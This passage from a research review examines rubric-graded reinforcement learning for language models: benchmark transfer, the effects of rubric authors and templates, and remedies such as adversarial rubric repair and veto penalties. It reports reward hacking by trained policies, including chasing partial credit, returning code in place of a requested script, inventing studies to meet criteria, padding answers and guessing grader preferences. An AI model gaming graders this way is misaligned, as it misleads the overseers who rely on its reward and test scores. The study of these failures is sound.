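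The largest gain was in remembering earlier instructions on MultiChallenge, from 23.6% to 45.7%, even though every training task was a single message. In one conversation, the user asks for replies of no more than three sentences and, eight turns later, asks for full camera instructions for photographing the Milky Way. The untrained model wrote a list totaling five sentences in all four attempts. The trained model kept to three sentences every time, which a model that had only learned to add lists and headings would not have done.

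Another of Surge's examples is harder to interpret. A user mentions loving to send flowers and later needs a gift recommendation. The untrained model mentions the flowers in its reasoning but leaves them out of its answer, while the trained model suggests a bouquet. That could be attentiveness or a habit of mentioning every detail the user has given, which presence-based criteria would reward.

Both outside benchmarks use a language model to grade answers against rubrics, so they may reward some of the same features as the training data. Surge sells this kind of data, ran these tests itself and helped Meta build AdvancedIF. It reports no role in building MultiChallenge, so that result is better evidence about new authors. Mehta and colleagues compared answers from before and after training and saw no systematic decline in quality, but they give no figures for this check and trained only one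 policy.

### Tests that a program grades

Programs can grade some outside benchmarks by running code or inspecting the files and records an agent leaves behind. A gain on such a test can't come from a judge favoring headings or confident wording.

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer-support department at a computer-parts retailer, where an agent has 23 tools for tasks such as looking up orders and processing returns. The researchers trained the open model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 tasks with rubrics written by experts. A language model used the rubrics to grade the agent's final responses. After training, the agent met every criterion on 36.8% of 150 other tasks, up from 25.4%. The tasks were split at random, so the training and test sets weren't separated by author.

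In a further experiment, Surge trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 office tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and managing calendars (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*). The model first imitated a stronger model's successful attempts, then trained by reinforcement learning with Python programs as graders.

The table gives the results on outside benchmarks. BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, τ²-Bench simulates customer service, and Toolathlon contains long tasks across 32 applications. SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench cover programming and command-line work.

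| Training data | Training grader | Outside test | Before | After | Outside grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexConstraints | Model with rubric | AdvancedIF | 28.2% | 36.6% | Model with rubric |
| ComplexConstraints | Model with rubric | MultiChallenge | 41.1% | 51.2% | Model with rubric |
| CoreCraft | Model with rubric | BFCL, parallel calls | 91.0% | 95.5% | Program |
| CoreCraft | Model with rubric | τ²-Bench, retail | 68.7% | 76.1% | Mostly program |
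| CoreCraft | Model with rubric | Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | Program |
| Office tasks | Program | Toolathlon | 22.2% | 31.8% | Program |
| Office tasks | Program | τ²-Bench | 54.8% | 60.1% | Mostly program |
| Office tasks | Program | BFCL-V4 | 55.7% | 59.2% | Program |
| Office tasks | Program | SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% | Program |
| Office tasks | Program | Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9% | 47.7% | Program |

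CoreCraft provides the best evidence here that rubric training can build real skill, because it is the only paper here that combines rubric-graded training with outside tests that a program grades. The Toolathlon gain also looks fairly stable, since the number of its 108 tasks solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19. But CoreCraft has no comparison policy trained on the same tasks with simpler rubrics, so the improvement may come more from practice in a realistic simulation than from the rubrics.

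These tests also can't detect bad habits in the prose. In one CoreCraft example, the trained model's email about a delivery gives the order number, current status, expected dates, the customer's next steps and a support contact. A customer would probably welcome all of that. But a policy can learn an annoying habit in the same training run as a real skill. If this policy put the same five parts into every message, its Toolathlon score might not change at all, because the scoring program checks only files and records.

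### What the office-work results add

The programming results are the most surprising, because the office tasks included no software engineering. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared the model's work on 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks before and after training. The share of attempts in which it ran formal tests rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the model had become better at pursuing a goal through a long task, which would help with both spreadsheets and code.

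To explain the improvement, the researchers studied the 77 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the trained model solved and the untrained one didn't. The overall scores imply a net gain of only about 42 tasks. If the 77 tasks come from the same runs as those scores, the trained model must also have failed about 35 tasks that the untrained one solved. Those failures would be a better place to look for harmful habits, but the researchers left them out of the close reading.

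The Toolathlon result is less independent than the programming results because Surge modeled the office tasks partly on Toolathlon and reused some of its tool software, though none of its tasks or graders.

The reward also had something close to a shared criterion, because it gave points for the same activity on every task. An attempt that met fewer than half of the grader's criteria could still earn 0.30 for making six tool calls, 0.05 for finishing normally and 0.05 for using several different tools. An attempt that met none of the criteria could earn 0.40, the same as one that met four in ten. These points gave the policy something to learn from on hard tasks, but the researchers acknowledge that they may explain part of the improvement in starting and finishing tasks. They didn't train a policy without them.

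An earlier version of the reward failed because it gave credit for parts of a task, and the policy learned to maximize that credit instead of completing the work. The grader was a program in that case too, so exploitable rewards are not limited to rubrics or language-model judges.

An outside test can expose a habit that a model applies to every question if the test includes cases where the habit is wrong. *TIER* (2026) compares policies trained on the same 1,240 tool-use examples with different reward formulas. One test, BFCL, includes questions for which none of the available functions is suitable, so the model should call none. The untrained model handled 79.1% of these correctly. After training with ToolRL, an earlier reward formula, it handled only 0.8% correctly, apparently because it had learned to call a function whatever the question. Its score on one set of ordinary function calls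 fell only from 88.8% to 84.1%, so the damage would have looked minor on a test with only ordinary calls.

Tests of a rubric-trained policy need similar counterexamples, such as questions that call for a single sentence, medical questions for which a referral would be pointless, and requests for plain text. The three-sentence conversation in MultiChallenge tests length this way, but its explicit instruction makes it easier than a case where the model must infer from the reader's needs that the answer should be short.

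### Earlier experiments on unseen authors

None of Surge's experiments isolates the effect of changing authors. The closest controlled work is *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019), which tested whether models learned the habits of the people who wrote questions for language-understanding datasets, as well as the task.

The study used three datasets and BERT, a small language model of the time. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, telling the model who had written each question raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%. The model could also identify prolific writers from their text alone. Its F1 scores, which account for both false alarms and misses, ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 for the five most productive writers in a second dataset, CommonsenseQA.

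The researchers then removed a group of five writers from the training data and tested the model on those writers' questions. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of the same size for all five groups they tried. Each group had only about 40 to 130 questions, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. On CommonsenseQA and the much larger MNLI, accuracy fell for some groups and rose for others.

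To check whether new writers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues took the five most productive writers in each dataset, one at a time, and moved 10 to 30% of the writer's questions into the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that the model had been unfamiliar with the writer. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI, perhaps because that dataset has more than 400,000 examples and relies less on a few people. The researchers recommended using different writers for the training and test sets.

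Later work traced some of these habits to the instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for the most common word pattern in the examples shown to writers for each of 14 datasets. On average, that pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 60% of the questions people then wrote. Sometimes it was more common in the questions than in the examples. In the Quoref dataset, 36% of the examples asked for a name in nearly the same words, and so did almost 60% of the collected questions.

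For two of the datasets, the study also compared questions from people who had seen examples with questions from people who hadn't, and found the usual pattern much less often among those who hadn't. This supports the suspicion that worked examples make rubric authors write alike, although writing questions is a different task from writing rubrics.

Parmar and colleagues then trained models only on questions with the common pattern and tested them on questions with and without it. On the six datasets they tested with two sizes of T5, the average score without the pattern was about 16% lower for the smaller model and 8% lower for the larger one. Today's models are far larger, so new wording may lower their scores less.

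That doesn't show whether habits learned in rubric training carry over. The earlier models learned from labeled examples, and the tests measured whether they could answer unfamiliar questions. A modern policy may interpret a new author's question correctly but still answer with the headings and caveats that earlier authors rewarded.

### Habits of form and reasoning about graders

Geva and colleagues' identification experiment also bears on whether a policy could guess who will grade it. If the same person writes the prompt and the rubric, the prompt may carry clues to that person's preferences. A small model could pick up such clues in 2019, so a modern policy very likely could too, but the experiment doesn't show that training leads a policy to use them.

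Surge's coding experiment illustrates how hard it is to tell from behavior alone whether learned habits carry over. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks with hidden tests. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried, four of which came out after Surge had collected the training tasks.

One task required default values to work in both named and unnamed functions. The untrained model tested only the unnamed form, which its code already handled, and failed the hidden tests. The trained model started with the named example in the specification and then tried several variations. Mehta and colleagues explain that when the grader is hidden, thorough testing gives the model its best evidence of whether it will earn the reward. But a model trying to give the user working code would run the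 same tests.

They read the model's reasoning as well as its commands, and the changes they describe are in how it follows the specification and checks its work. They concentrated on tasks the model had newly solved, so their sample wasn't suited to finding exploitation. Clearer evidence would come from a policy that mentions a grader in its reasoning and changes its answer as a result, or from a belief test like Apollo Research's. Laboratories could use their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, to report how often such reasoning appears. Those figures would be useful here only if they covered environments the model hadn't trained on and showed whether the reasoning affected what it did.

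If policies trained on many environments reasoned this way in unfamiliar ones, that would support the concern that broad training teaches policies to pursue reward in general. It wouldn't show that similar rubrics were the cause, because guessing what a grader rewards helps a policy more when graders differ. A policy that puts headings in every answer is weak evidence for the concern, because it could follow that habit without any notion of a grader.

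### A test with unseen authors

A better experiment would change one source of similarity at a time. Researchers would train a policy on rubrics from a known group of authors, then have both the trained policy and the untrained model answer a fixed set of new prompts. Several groups would write rubrics for those prompts without seeing the answers. Since the prompts and answers would stay the same, any difference in the scores must come from the grading.

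| What changes | What stays the same | What a smaller gain would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The authors | Instructions, template, judge | The policy learned particular people's preferences |
| The template | Type of author, judge | It learned demands that the template repeats |
| The model that writes the rubrics | Instructions, judge | It learned that model's tendencies |
| The judge | Rubrics | It learned to exploit the first judge's mistakes |

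The template comparison needs new authors because people who have used the old template may keep following it from memory. The researchers would randomly assign each new author to the old template or a new one.

New authors may also be stricter, so the experiment should compare gains instead of final scores:

D = (T₁ − U₁) − (T₂ − U₂)

T is the trained policy's score and U is the untrained model's. The subscript 1 marks rubrics from the training authors, and 2 marks rubrics from new authors. Suppose training raises the score from 50 to 70 under the first set of rubrics and from 45 to 57 under the second. Then D = 20 − 12 = 8, so eight of the 20 points did not carry over to the new authors.

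A positive D could also mean that the new rubrics are worse at detecting improvement. Grading a stronger model that never trained on any of these rubrics would help rule that out. If its lead over the untrained model is about the same under both sets, the rubrics are similarly sensitive.

Experts who haven't seen any rubric should also compare answers from before and after training. Score gains might carry over to every author, template and judge while the experts still prefer the old answers. In that case, the policy would have learned something rubrics in general reward, and hiring different authors wouldn't fix it. The medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with their stronger judge may be an example.

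The number of authors matters more than the number of prompts, because a thousand rubrics from two new authors would mostly measure those two people's tastes. The researchers could split 20 authors into four groups of five and train four policies, each without one group's rubrics. Every author would then be new in one run and familiar in the other three. Repeating each run once, for eight runs in total, would show how much the results vary by chance.

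Suppliers would have to provide anonymous author labels and records of which instructions each author followed. The labels would be of little use if many authors had secretly used the same chatbot, so at least the new authors should write under supervision.

The researchers could use the same policies to test for guessing. Suppose one training author consistently rewarded tables and another rewarded short paragraphs. The researchers would rewrite each test prompt in both authors' styles without changing the request. A policy with a fixed habit would use the same format for both versions, while one that had learned to guess the grader from the prompt's style would switch between tables and paragraphs.

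## Ways to make rubrics less alike and harder to exploit

Most published remedies for reward hacking repair one rubric at a time. A repaired rubric can be much harder to exploit and still reward the same things as every other rubric in the training set. *InfiMed-ORBIT* is unusual in that it counted near-duplicate criteria across cases, and it found far fewer when the rubric-writing model was given retrieved examples. For the methods below, the effect on repetition mostly has to be inferred from their design.

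### Attacking a rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for a rubric's gaps before a policy can find them. Their system, RubricArmor, has a language model write a rubric from the prompt. The same model then acts as an attacker and writes a complete answer meant to pass every criterion but seriously fail the task. A separate judge grades the answer. If it passes every criterion, another copy of the model, which sees neither the criteria nor the scores, decides whether the defect is real and serious.

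A confirmed defect triggers a repair. The new rubric replaces the old one only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing copy of the model finds the other valid criteria intact. This cycle runs for up to seven rounds but stops after three without an accepted change. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric adds the missing factual check.

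The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the prompt picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets. The best competing method reached 74.0% and RubricArmor 77.1%. RubricArmor worked well only when the attacker wrote an actual bad answer. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers that satisfied the rubric without trying to make them bad.

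The repaired rubrics also helped in training. The researchers trained three small models on 2,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. Both exceptions were raw win rates for Qwen2.5-7B, where a method called Chasing the Tail did slightly better. RubricArmor led on those tests too when the scoring adjusted for length or style, which suggests that its policy relied less on long or heavily formatted answers.

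The attacker looks only for bad answers that pass, so it would probably miss criteria that fail good answers, such as the nursemaid's elbow criterion that requires the phrase "ligament laxity". An attack also counts only if it earns full marks, but a policy can gain from much less, such as one extra point on every prompt for using headings.

RubricArmor requires each criterion to state the facts a judge needs, which should make criteria more specific to their prompts. But one model writes, attacks and repairs all the rubrics, so any fault it fails to detect can survive in all of them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues suggest saving money by sharing confirmed defects across similar prompts, which would be sensible but would also put the same repair into many rubrics.

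### Adding criteria during training

A policy changes as it trains, and its later exploits may not resemble any that an attacker imagined beforehand. Three methods therefore revise rubrics in response to the policy's answers.

| Method | What it compares | Who writes the new criteria | How long they last |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | Answers from the current policy and an earlier version of it | o3-mini | Written afresh at each step |
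| CARE | The policy's top-scoring answer and a model answer by GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-72B | Kept for the prompt's next appearance |
| EvoRubric | The policy's eight answers to a prompt | The policy itself | Up to ten kept per prompt, until all the answers satisfy them |

OnlineRubrics, a method by Rezaei and colleagues, adds new criteria to Scale AI's human-written rubrics. For each prompt, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers and writes criteria for differences the rubric misses. After it removes duplicates, about eight new criteria remain, and they count toward the reward alongside the original ones. On AlpacaEval, a general instruction-following test, a policy trained on the human rubrics alone had a win rate of 46.4%. Adding the new criteria raised this to 54.0% when the comparison answers came from the untrained model and 55.0% when they came from the policy's previous version. Much of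 the gain disappeared after adjusting for answer length, which lowered these win rates to 31.5% and 30.4%, compared with 28.0% for the human rubrics alone.

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) revises rubrics during training by comparing the policy's answers with fixed reference answers. GPT-4.1 writes a reference answer to each prompt with the rubric in view, and the researchers keep only those that two other models accept. During training, Qwen2.5-72B compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with the reference. If the policy appears to be exploiting a criterion, Qwen rewrites the criterion or adds one that forbids the exploit. Otherwise, it finds the most important difference in quality and revises the rubric to test for it.

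One prompt asked for a sports broadcast script, but its rubric checked only that the answer was a script. The policy returned Python code. CARE added a criterion requiring a broadcast script, which a policy can't satisfy with a habit learned on other prompts.

The reference answer makes these decisions much more reliable. Two strong models both agreed with 95.2% of CARE's hacking verdicts when Qwen could see the reference and with 65.3% when it couldn't. The CARE policy's win rate against the GPT-4.1 answers rose throughout 300 training steps and reached 47%, while the win rate of a policy trained on fixed rubrics peaked around step 100 and then declined. Because CARE had used those same answers to guide training, the researchers also compared its policy with a model that had no part in the training, and the win rate against that model rose from 16% to 69%. CARE's extra comparisons made each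 training step take 41% longer.

Making criteria more demanding wasn't enough by itself. A version of CARE that looked only for quality differences, not exploits, peaked around step 200 and then got worse. This may be because a policy can meet some demanding criteria with invented details. For example, for a question about music and plant growth, CARE required at least two named studies or experiments. A policy could invent two, and a judge that can't look them up might accept them.

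*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy to write criteria as well as answers. The policy proposes four sets of new criteria for each prompt. A frozen copy of the original model removes invalid criteria, and a separate judge applies the rest. The policy earns a reward for criteria that are valid, that distinguish between its current answers, and that rank those answers much as the other sets do.

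On HealthBench, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 38.9 with fixed rubrics, 42.3 when GPT-4.1 wrote additions to the rubrics, and 45.1 with EvoRubric, each averaged over three runs. Human annotators compared the last two policies on 50 medical prompts and preferred EvoRubric's answer on 48% and the other policy's on 38%. They judged EvoRubric's answers more concise far more often than less concise, but also somewhat less complete. This trade-off is encouraging because rubric training has often produced long answers that cover everything.

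### Whether the additions become alike

All three methods use one model and one set of instructions to write every addition. The same arrangement produced the repetitive rubrics, although here the model is also given answers to the particular prompt.

Rezaei and colleagues used a language model to sort the OnlineRubrics additions into themes. The ten most common included reproducibility, practicality, clear organization, evidence and the handling of uncertainty. If each sample belongs to one theme, the shares of these ten add up to about two thirds of the samples. Most of these themes could apply to almost any prompt, but the results don't show that the rubrics became more alike, because a theme is much broader than a criterion and the researchers didn't sort the human criteria the same way.

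The printed examples provide more direct evidence. One set of additions concerns a chemical synthesis and another concerns a gene that protects neurons. Both require the answer to stay in one language, and both ask it to be focused and leave out side issues. The language requirement has an obvious source, because the instructions to o3-mini tell it to watch for language switching that might confuse the judge. The neuron set also asks for "well-defined sections, subheadings, or bullet points". (Human authors aren't immune to this. The original rubric for the synthesis already gave three points for bold section titles.)

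EvoRubric partly defends against shared criteria by screening out two of the most common ones. Its instructions for screening medical criteria exclude generic advice such as "consult a doctor", unless the prompt makes it critical, and formatting demands unrelated to clinical accuracy. Three annotators checked the criteria stored for 20 prompts at the end of training and found 5% invalid, compared with 39% in a run without screening. On a Chinese medical test, the policy trained without screening scored 47.8, below the untrained model's 49.3.

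Even with screening, the stored criteria became less varied. The share that were valid and tested something distinct that the original rubric had missed fell from 89% after the first pass through the data to 75% after the fourth. Invalid criteria account for only part of the drop. At the end, 31 of the 157 stored criteria, about 20%, were valid but repeated another stored criterion or one in the original rubric.

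Those figures measure repetition only within each prompt. The annotators didn't compare criteria from different prompts, so a demand that appeared in all 20 rubrics would have counted as distinct 20 times. The reward for agreement between sets might encourage such demands, since four drafts by the same policy are more likely to share a familiar criterion than an unusual one.

A developer could check for this with little effort by running the near-duplicate count from *InfiMed-ORBIT* on the added criteria after each pass. Alternatively, the developer could show the writing model the additions it has used most often on other prompts and tell it to avoid them unless the current prompt needs them.

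### Tying credit to a fact in the prompt

*MetaRubric* makes stock answers less profitable by using pairs of prompts that differ in one fact. An answer that ignores the fact loses credit.

Suppose one parent asks about a fever in a three-week-old baby and another asks about the same fever in a three-year-old. A fever in a newborn needs urgent medical attention, so the same text can't be a good answer to both parents, even though advice to offer fluids, watch the temperature and see a doctor if things get worse reads equally well under either question.

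The earlier two-part formula shows why such pairs are useful against shared criteria. Let x and x′ be the two prompts, and grade one answer y against both:

R(x, y) − R(x′, y) = (1 − a)[P(x, y) − P(x′, y)]

The shared part, aS(y), depends only on the text of the answer, so it cancels. For example, headings, a closing caveat and a confident tone add the same amount on both sides. Only content that suits one prompt better than the other can produce a difference. This explanation of why the comparison works is simplified, and *MetaRubric* uses a different formula for its reward.

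This remedy addresses reusable answers more directly than the others in this section, and it can leave the wording of the shared criteria unchanged. It requires carefully chosen pairs, because a penalty for ignoring the changed fact would punish good answers if that fact doesn't affect the right answer.

A policy might also learn to mention the fact without using it, for instance by starting with "Since your baby is three weeks old" and then giving the stock advice. Judges may well give credit for this, since the judges in *MetaRubric*'s deletion test usually gave credit even when the required content was missing. To catch this, the judge would have to check that the advice itself had changed.

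### Requiring criteria to hold together

A plain weighted sum lets an answer make up for a serious omission with minor points. Protocol-level rubrics, proposed in September 2026, instead give credit for related criteria only when an answer meets all of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that regrouping the existing criteria, without rewording them, recovered about a third of the loss on HealthBench's consensus criteria.

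An invented example shows how grouping criteria can reverse a ranking. A rubric for the newborn with a fever has ten equally weighted criteria. Three of them form a group, which requires the answer to recognize that the baby's age matters, state that this fever is urgent, and tell the parent where to go. Answer A meets nine criteria, missing only the one about urgency, while Answer B meets eight, including all three in the group.

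| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met in the group of three | 2 | 3 |
| Other criteria met | 7 | 5 |
| Score under a plain sum | 9/10 | 8/10 |
| Score if the group earns credit only when complete | 7/10 | 8/10 |

Training favors the answer that never tells the parent to hurry when the reward is a plain sum, but favors the other answer when the criteria are grouped. The criteria in the real experiment stayed the same, so the recovered third can't be due to better authors or more varied wording. Part of the harm came from how the reward combined the criteria. The remaining two thirds could have several causes, including criteria missing from the rubrics.

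Grouping criteria can make a shared criterion harder to exploit, though it doesn't make rubrics less alike. For example, if a caveat earns credit only when the response also includes the correct warning signs, a policy gains nothing by adding the caveat alone.

Rewarding an answer only when it meets every criterion makes the reward sparser. If a policy meets each of three criteria 40% of the time, independently, it meets all three only 6.4% of the time. About 35% of rollout groups of 16 would then contain no answer that meets all three, and the policy would learn nothing about those criteria from those groups. With separate scoring, each criterion would almost always have at least one answer in the group that meets it.

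CARE uses a stricter rule for the criteria it adds against exploits. Its reward is

R_veto = R × Π s_r

where R is the ordinary score and the product runs over the anti-exploit criteria. Each s_r is 1 if the answer satisfies the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, so a single violation reduces the whole reward to zero. Li, Song and colleagues compared this with treating the same kind of criteria as ordinary items in the average, using a version of CARE that only repairs exploits. The veto version scored higher on all the benchmarks, for example 82.9% versus 80.8% on InfoBench, which tests detailed instructions.

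A veto also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags a violation in a good answer, training discourages everything in that answer. CARE's reference answers reduce this risk, so a system without them has more reason to use a smaller penalty.

### Penalties that every rubric shares

RIFL, the training method that accompanies Meta's AdvancedIF benchmark, adds fixed negative criteria to discourage policies from gaming the judge. Because rubrics share these criteria, a policy should learn to satisfy them as quickly as it learns to add a stock caveat.

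That can be an advantage. In the earlier example, inventing statistics could increase reward on average because some authors forgot to penalize it. If every rubric includes the penalty, inventing statistics always loses more reward than it gains.

A shared penalty is most useful when the fault is bad on nearly every prompt and the judge can recognize it reliably. A penalty for praising one's own answer is a good candidate. A penalty for switching languages is less suitable, since a language lesson may need two languages. The policy should also be unable to avoid the penalty without stopping the behavior. If the criterion forbids the words "this answer is complete", the policy can make the same claim in other words.

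The penalty for padding must also outweigh what padding gains. In a rubric with 30 equally weighted criteria, padding that satisfies two extra criteria gains 2/30 and violating one criterion against padding loses 1/30, so padding still raises the score. Giving the criterion against padding more weight, or making it a veto, would fix this if the judge is accurate enough.

The criterion is ideal as a penalty because it stops affecting the update once no answer in a rollout group commits the fault, and affects it again as soon as some answers do.

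Two studies tested fixed criteria taken from the same earlier work. Li, Song and colleagues added two generic criteria against hacking to every rubric, and the policy did slightly better than with ordinary rubrics on all three benchmarks. Its win rate against the reference answers also held up longer, but began to fall after about step 220. They conclude that fixed criteria can't stop exploits that emerge later.

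Rezaei and colleagues got mixed results with the fixed requirements. The policy's score on their general rubrics fell from 61.0 to 59.4, and its raw AlpacaEval win rate fell from 46.4% to 44.4%, but its length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.0% to 30.3%. This would make sense if the requirements discouraged padding that both the rubrics and an unadjusted judge tended to reward. Both versions of OnlineRubrics beat the fixed requirements on every measure, except that one version fell just short on one of them.

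Fixed penalties therefore seem most useful as a cheap first layer against known faults, with something more adaptive for the rest.

### Mixing authors, templates and models

A more direct response to shared authorship is to use more authors, which needn't cost much if they are language models. A developer can assign each prompt at random to one of six models instead of sending them all to one. The number of rubrics stays the same, and the expected price per rubric is the average of the six models' prices. The developer could also use several versions of the instructions, with different worked examples, which would add only the time needed to write and check them.

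Human authors are more expensive because each one needs training. At Mercor's top rate of $150 for completing its rubric-writing course, training 20 people to write a total of 1,000 rubrics would cost $3,000, and training 200 would cost $30,000. The difference is $27 per rubric, which is modest when an expert spends hours on each. Reviewing the work of 200 people would probably cost more than the course, and it would need a variety of reviewers too, or their preferences could make the rubrics alike.

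Differences in quality between rubric authors matter more than differences in strictness. If a harsh author gave every answer to a prompt 0.2 less than a lenient author did, the advantages under GRPO would be the same. But the choice of rubric-writing model mattered a lot in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, so a mixture that included the weaker models could easily do worse than the best model alone, even if it reduced repetition.

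Mixing rubrics from different models also dilutes a bad habit without necessarily reversing it. Suppose one of six models always writes rubrics that reward an opening summary, which adds 0.05 to the score, and the other five models' rubrics ignore summaries. With random assignment, a summary still adds about 0.008 on average. The policy might learn to add summaries more slowly, but nothing discourages them unless some of the other rubrics penalize needless ones. If all six models' rubrics reward summaries, mixing them doesn't help. Human authors might add more variety than a sixth model, particularly by including requirements that models tend to miss.

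None of the training studies described here tests this remedy. RubricHub used the same combination of models for every question, and Gunjal and colleagues trained each policy on rubrics from only one model. Guan and colleagues compared two kinds of starting rubrics, but didn't train a policy on a mixture. Their final scores were 44.6 with expert-written rubrics and 45.1 with model-written ones.

If RubricHub's developers kept the separate drafts that their pipeline merges, they may be able to run the missing comparison with fairly little extra work. They could train one policy on a single model's drafts and another on drafts chosen at random from all the models, using the same questions and judge for both. They should also train a policy on each of the other models' drafts alone, so that a gain from mixing isn't confused with a gain from including a better author.
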